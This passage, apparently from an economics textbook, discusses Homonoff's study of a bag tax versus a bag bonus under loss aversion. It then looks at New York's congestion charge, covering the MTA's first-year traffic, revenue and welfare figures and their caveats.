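where $\alpha$ measures how much more a loss weighs than a gain. If $\alpha$ is 1, the two policies have the same effect. If it is 2, a tax of five cents works like a bonus of ten.

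Lower awareness of the bonus explains part of the difference. In a survey, 98 percent of customers knew about the tax, but only 52 percent knew about the bonus. If only those who knew about the bonus responded to it, its overall effect of 2 points would mean about 4 points among them, still far below the tax's 42. After adjusting for awareness, Homonoff finds a value of $\alpha$ at the high end of earlier estimates and concludes that something else may also have contributed. The tax could have changed what people thought was acceptable, though customers' attitudes to bags and to pollution rules did not seem to change after it began. The policies also differed in ways unrelated to gains and losses, since the tax was a law that applied in every shop and the bonus was a discount that a few chains had chosen to offer.

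It is therefore unsafe to assume that people respond equally to losses and gains of small everyday sums. A planner who calculates the tax needed to change behavior, then offers a subsidy of the same size instead, may see little response. The study does not show how large a bonus would have matched the tax's effect, or whether the difference is as great for large sums, such as a subsidy for a car. It also covers mostly affluent neighborhoods.

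Loss aversion also complicates the Pigouvian rule. Suppose a disposable bag does five cents of harm and is taxed at five cents, but people feel the tax as ten. Someone who considers bringing their own bag an eight-cent nuisance will bring one to avoid the tax, although this costs society three cents more than using a disposable bag. If the feeling of loss does not count as a social cost, the right tax is only 2.5 cents. A large response to a tax therefore does not show that the tax is the right size.

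Homonoff measured behavior, not welfare. If every household in Montgomery County shopped once a week, the tax would save more than 18 million bags a year, but whether that makes people better off depends on how much harm each bag does and how much trouble people go to to avoid one. The effects on budgets are clearer. The tax raises money that Montgomery County spends on protecting water quality, while the bonus costs the stores money and probably goes mostly to customers who would have brought their own bags anyway. In stores without a bonus, 16 percent of customers already used no disposable bags, compared with 18 percent in stores that paid one.

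### New York's congestion charge

Since January 5, 2025, drivers have had to pay a toll, $9 at peak times, to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), gives figures for the first year. The MTA has an interest in the program's success because it runs the toll and uses the revenue for public transport.

| Measure | Change in the first year |
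|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −11% |
| Distance driven in the zone | −7.1% |
| Morning rush-hour speed at crossings into and out of the zone | +23% |
| Weekday vehicle speed in the zone | +4% |
| Bus speed in the zone | +2.3% |
| Subway trips into the zone | +9% |

About 73,000 fewer vehicles entered the zone each day, or 27 million over the year. The reduction varied by month. For August 2025, MTA (2025) reported 14 percent fewer vehicles than its baseline.

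Drivers gained most at the bridges and tunnels. A 23 percent increase in speed shortens a crossing by about 19 percent, and in the Holland Tunnel, where speeds rose by 51 percent, trips take about a third less time. The MTA reports that some drivers save as much as 15 minutes each way. Inside the zone, the gain is small. A 4 percent increase in speed shortens a 20-minute trip by less than a minute.

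The charge had raised $518 million after costs by November 2025, and the MTA expected more than $550 million for the full year, above the $500 million target. The MTA uses the money to support $15 billion of investment in public transport, including new trains, signals and an extension of the Second Avenue subway.

According to CBS News' *Congestion pricing reducing traffic in NYC, increasing revenue after first 6 months*, the Regional Plan Association used data from the navigation app Waze and found that delays had fallen by 25 percent in the zone, 14 percent in parts of Bergen County in New Jersey and 9 percent across the metropolitan region. The association is not neutral, since its president praised the program in the MTA's anniversary announcement.

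Its analysis bears on a common objection to tolls, that drivers will detour around the charged area and clog other roads. In Streetsblog NYC's *Congestion Pricing Is Cutting Traffic Jams in New York and New Jersey* (2025), the association's vice president Rachel Weinberger rejects this, arguing that people who take public transport into Manhattan also stop driving through the places on the way. The MTA's own counts are consistent with her argument. Traffic fell by 7.4 percent on the Cross Bronx Expressway and 5 percent on the Brooklyn-Queens Expressway, two major roads outside the zone.

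These comparisons over time don't include a similar area without a charge, so other changes in the city can affect them. This matters most for effects only indirectly related to the toll. The MTA cites a Cornell University study that found 22 percent less fine-particle pollution in the zone, with reductions across the city and its suburbs. The 22 percent drop is twice the fall in traffic, and vehicles are only one source of such particles, so other causes may account for part of it. The MTA also points to a record Broadway season and a 6.3 percent rise in sales tax receipts, but the second figure is for the whole city, and neither shows that the toll caused the growth. They do make it unlikely that the charge badly damaged business.

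The fall in traffic right after the charge began, the rise in subway trips and the much faster crossings are good evidence that the toll changed behavior, but they are not enough to show that it raised welfare. Toll payments are a transfer, so the net gain is the time saved by those who still travel, plus cleaner air and fewer crashes, minus what people lose by giving up their trips and the cost of running the system.

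We can roughly estimate how much time the toll has to save to make up for the trips it deters. A driver who stops driving because of a $9 toll loses at most $9, since they could have paid it and made the trip. If the losses are spread evenly between zero and $9, they average $4.50, or about $330,000 a day for 73,000 vehicles. Some 590,000 vehicles a day still enter the zone, so each would have to save time worth about 56 cents to offset that loss. At $18 an hour, that is just under two minutes, which is about what a 23 percent increase in speed saves on a crossing that used to take ten minutes.

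The estimate is crude, because not every vehicle pays $9 and the 23 percent applies only to the morning rush hour. It also leaves out health benefits and the time saved by bus passengers, who don't pay the toll. If the charge really reduced delays across the whole region by 9 percent, the savings for drivers outside the zone would probably be larger than any effect inside it. But that regional effect is the hardest to attribute to the toll, since many other things influence traffic across a metropolitan area.

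Whether paying drivers benefit also depends on how the revenue is used. New York invests it in public transport instead of refunding it, so a driver whose time savings are worth less than the $9 toll is worse off unless those investments make up the difference. Some of the projects will take years to finish. The US Department of Transportation has tried to end the program, but in May 2025 a court issued a preliminary injunction that kept the toll in place while the case continued.
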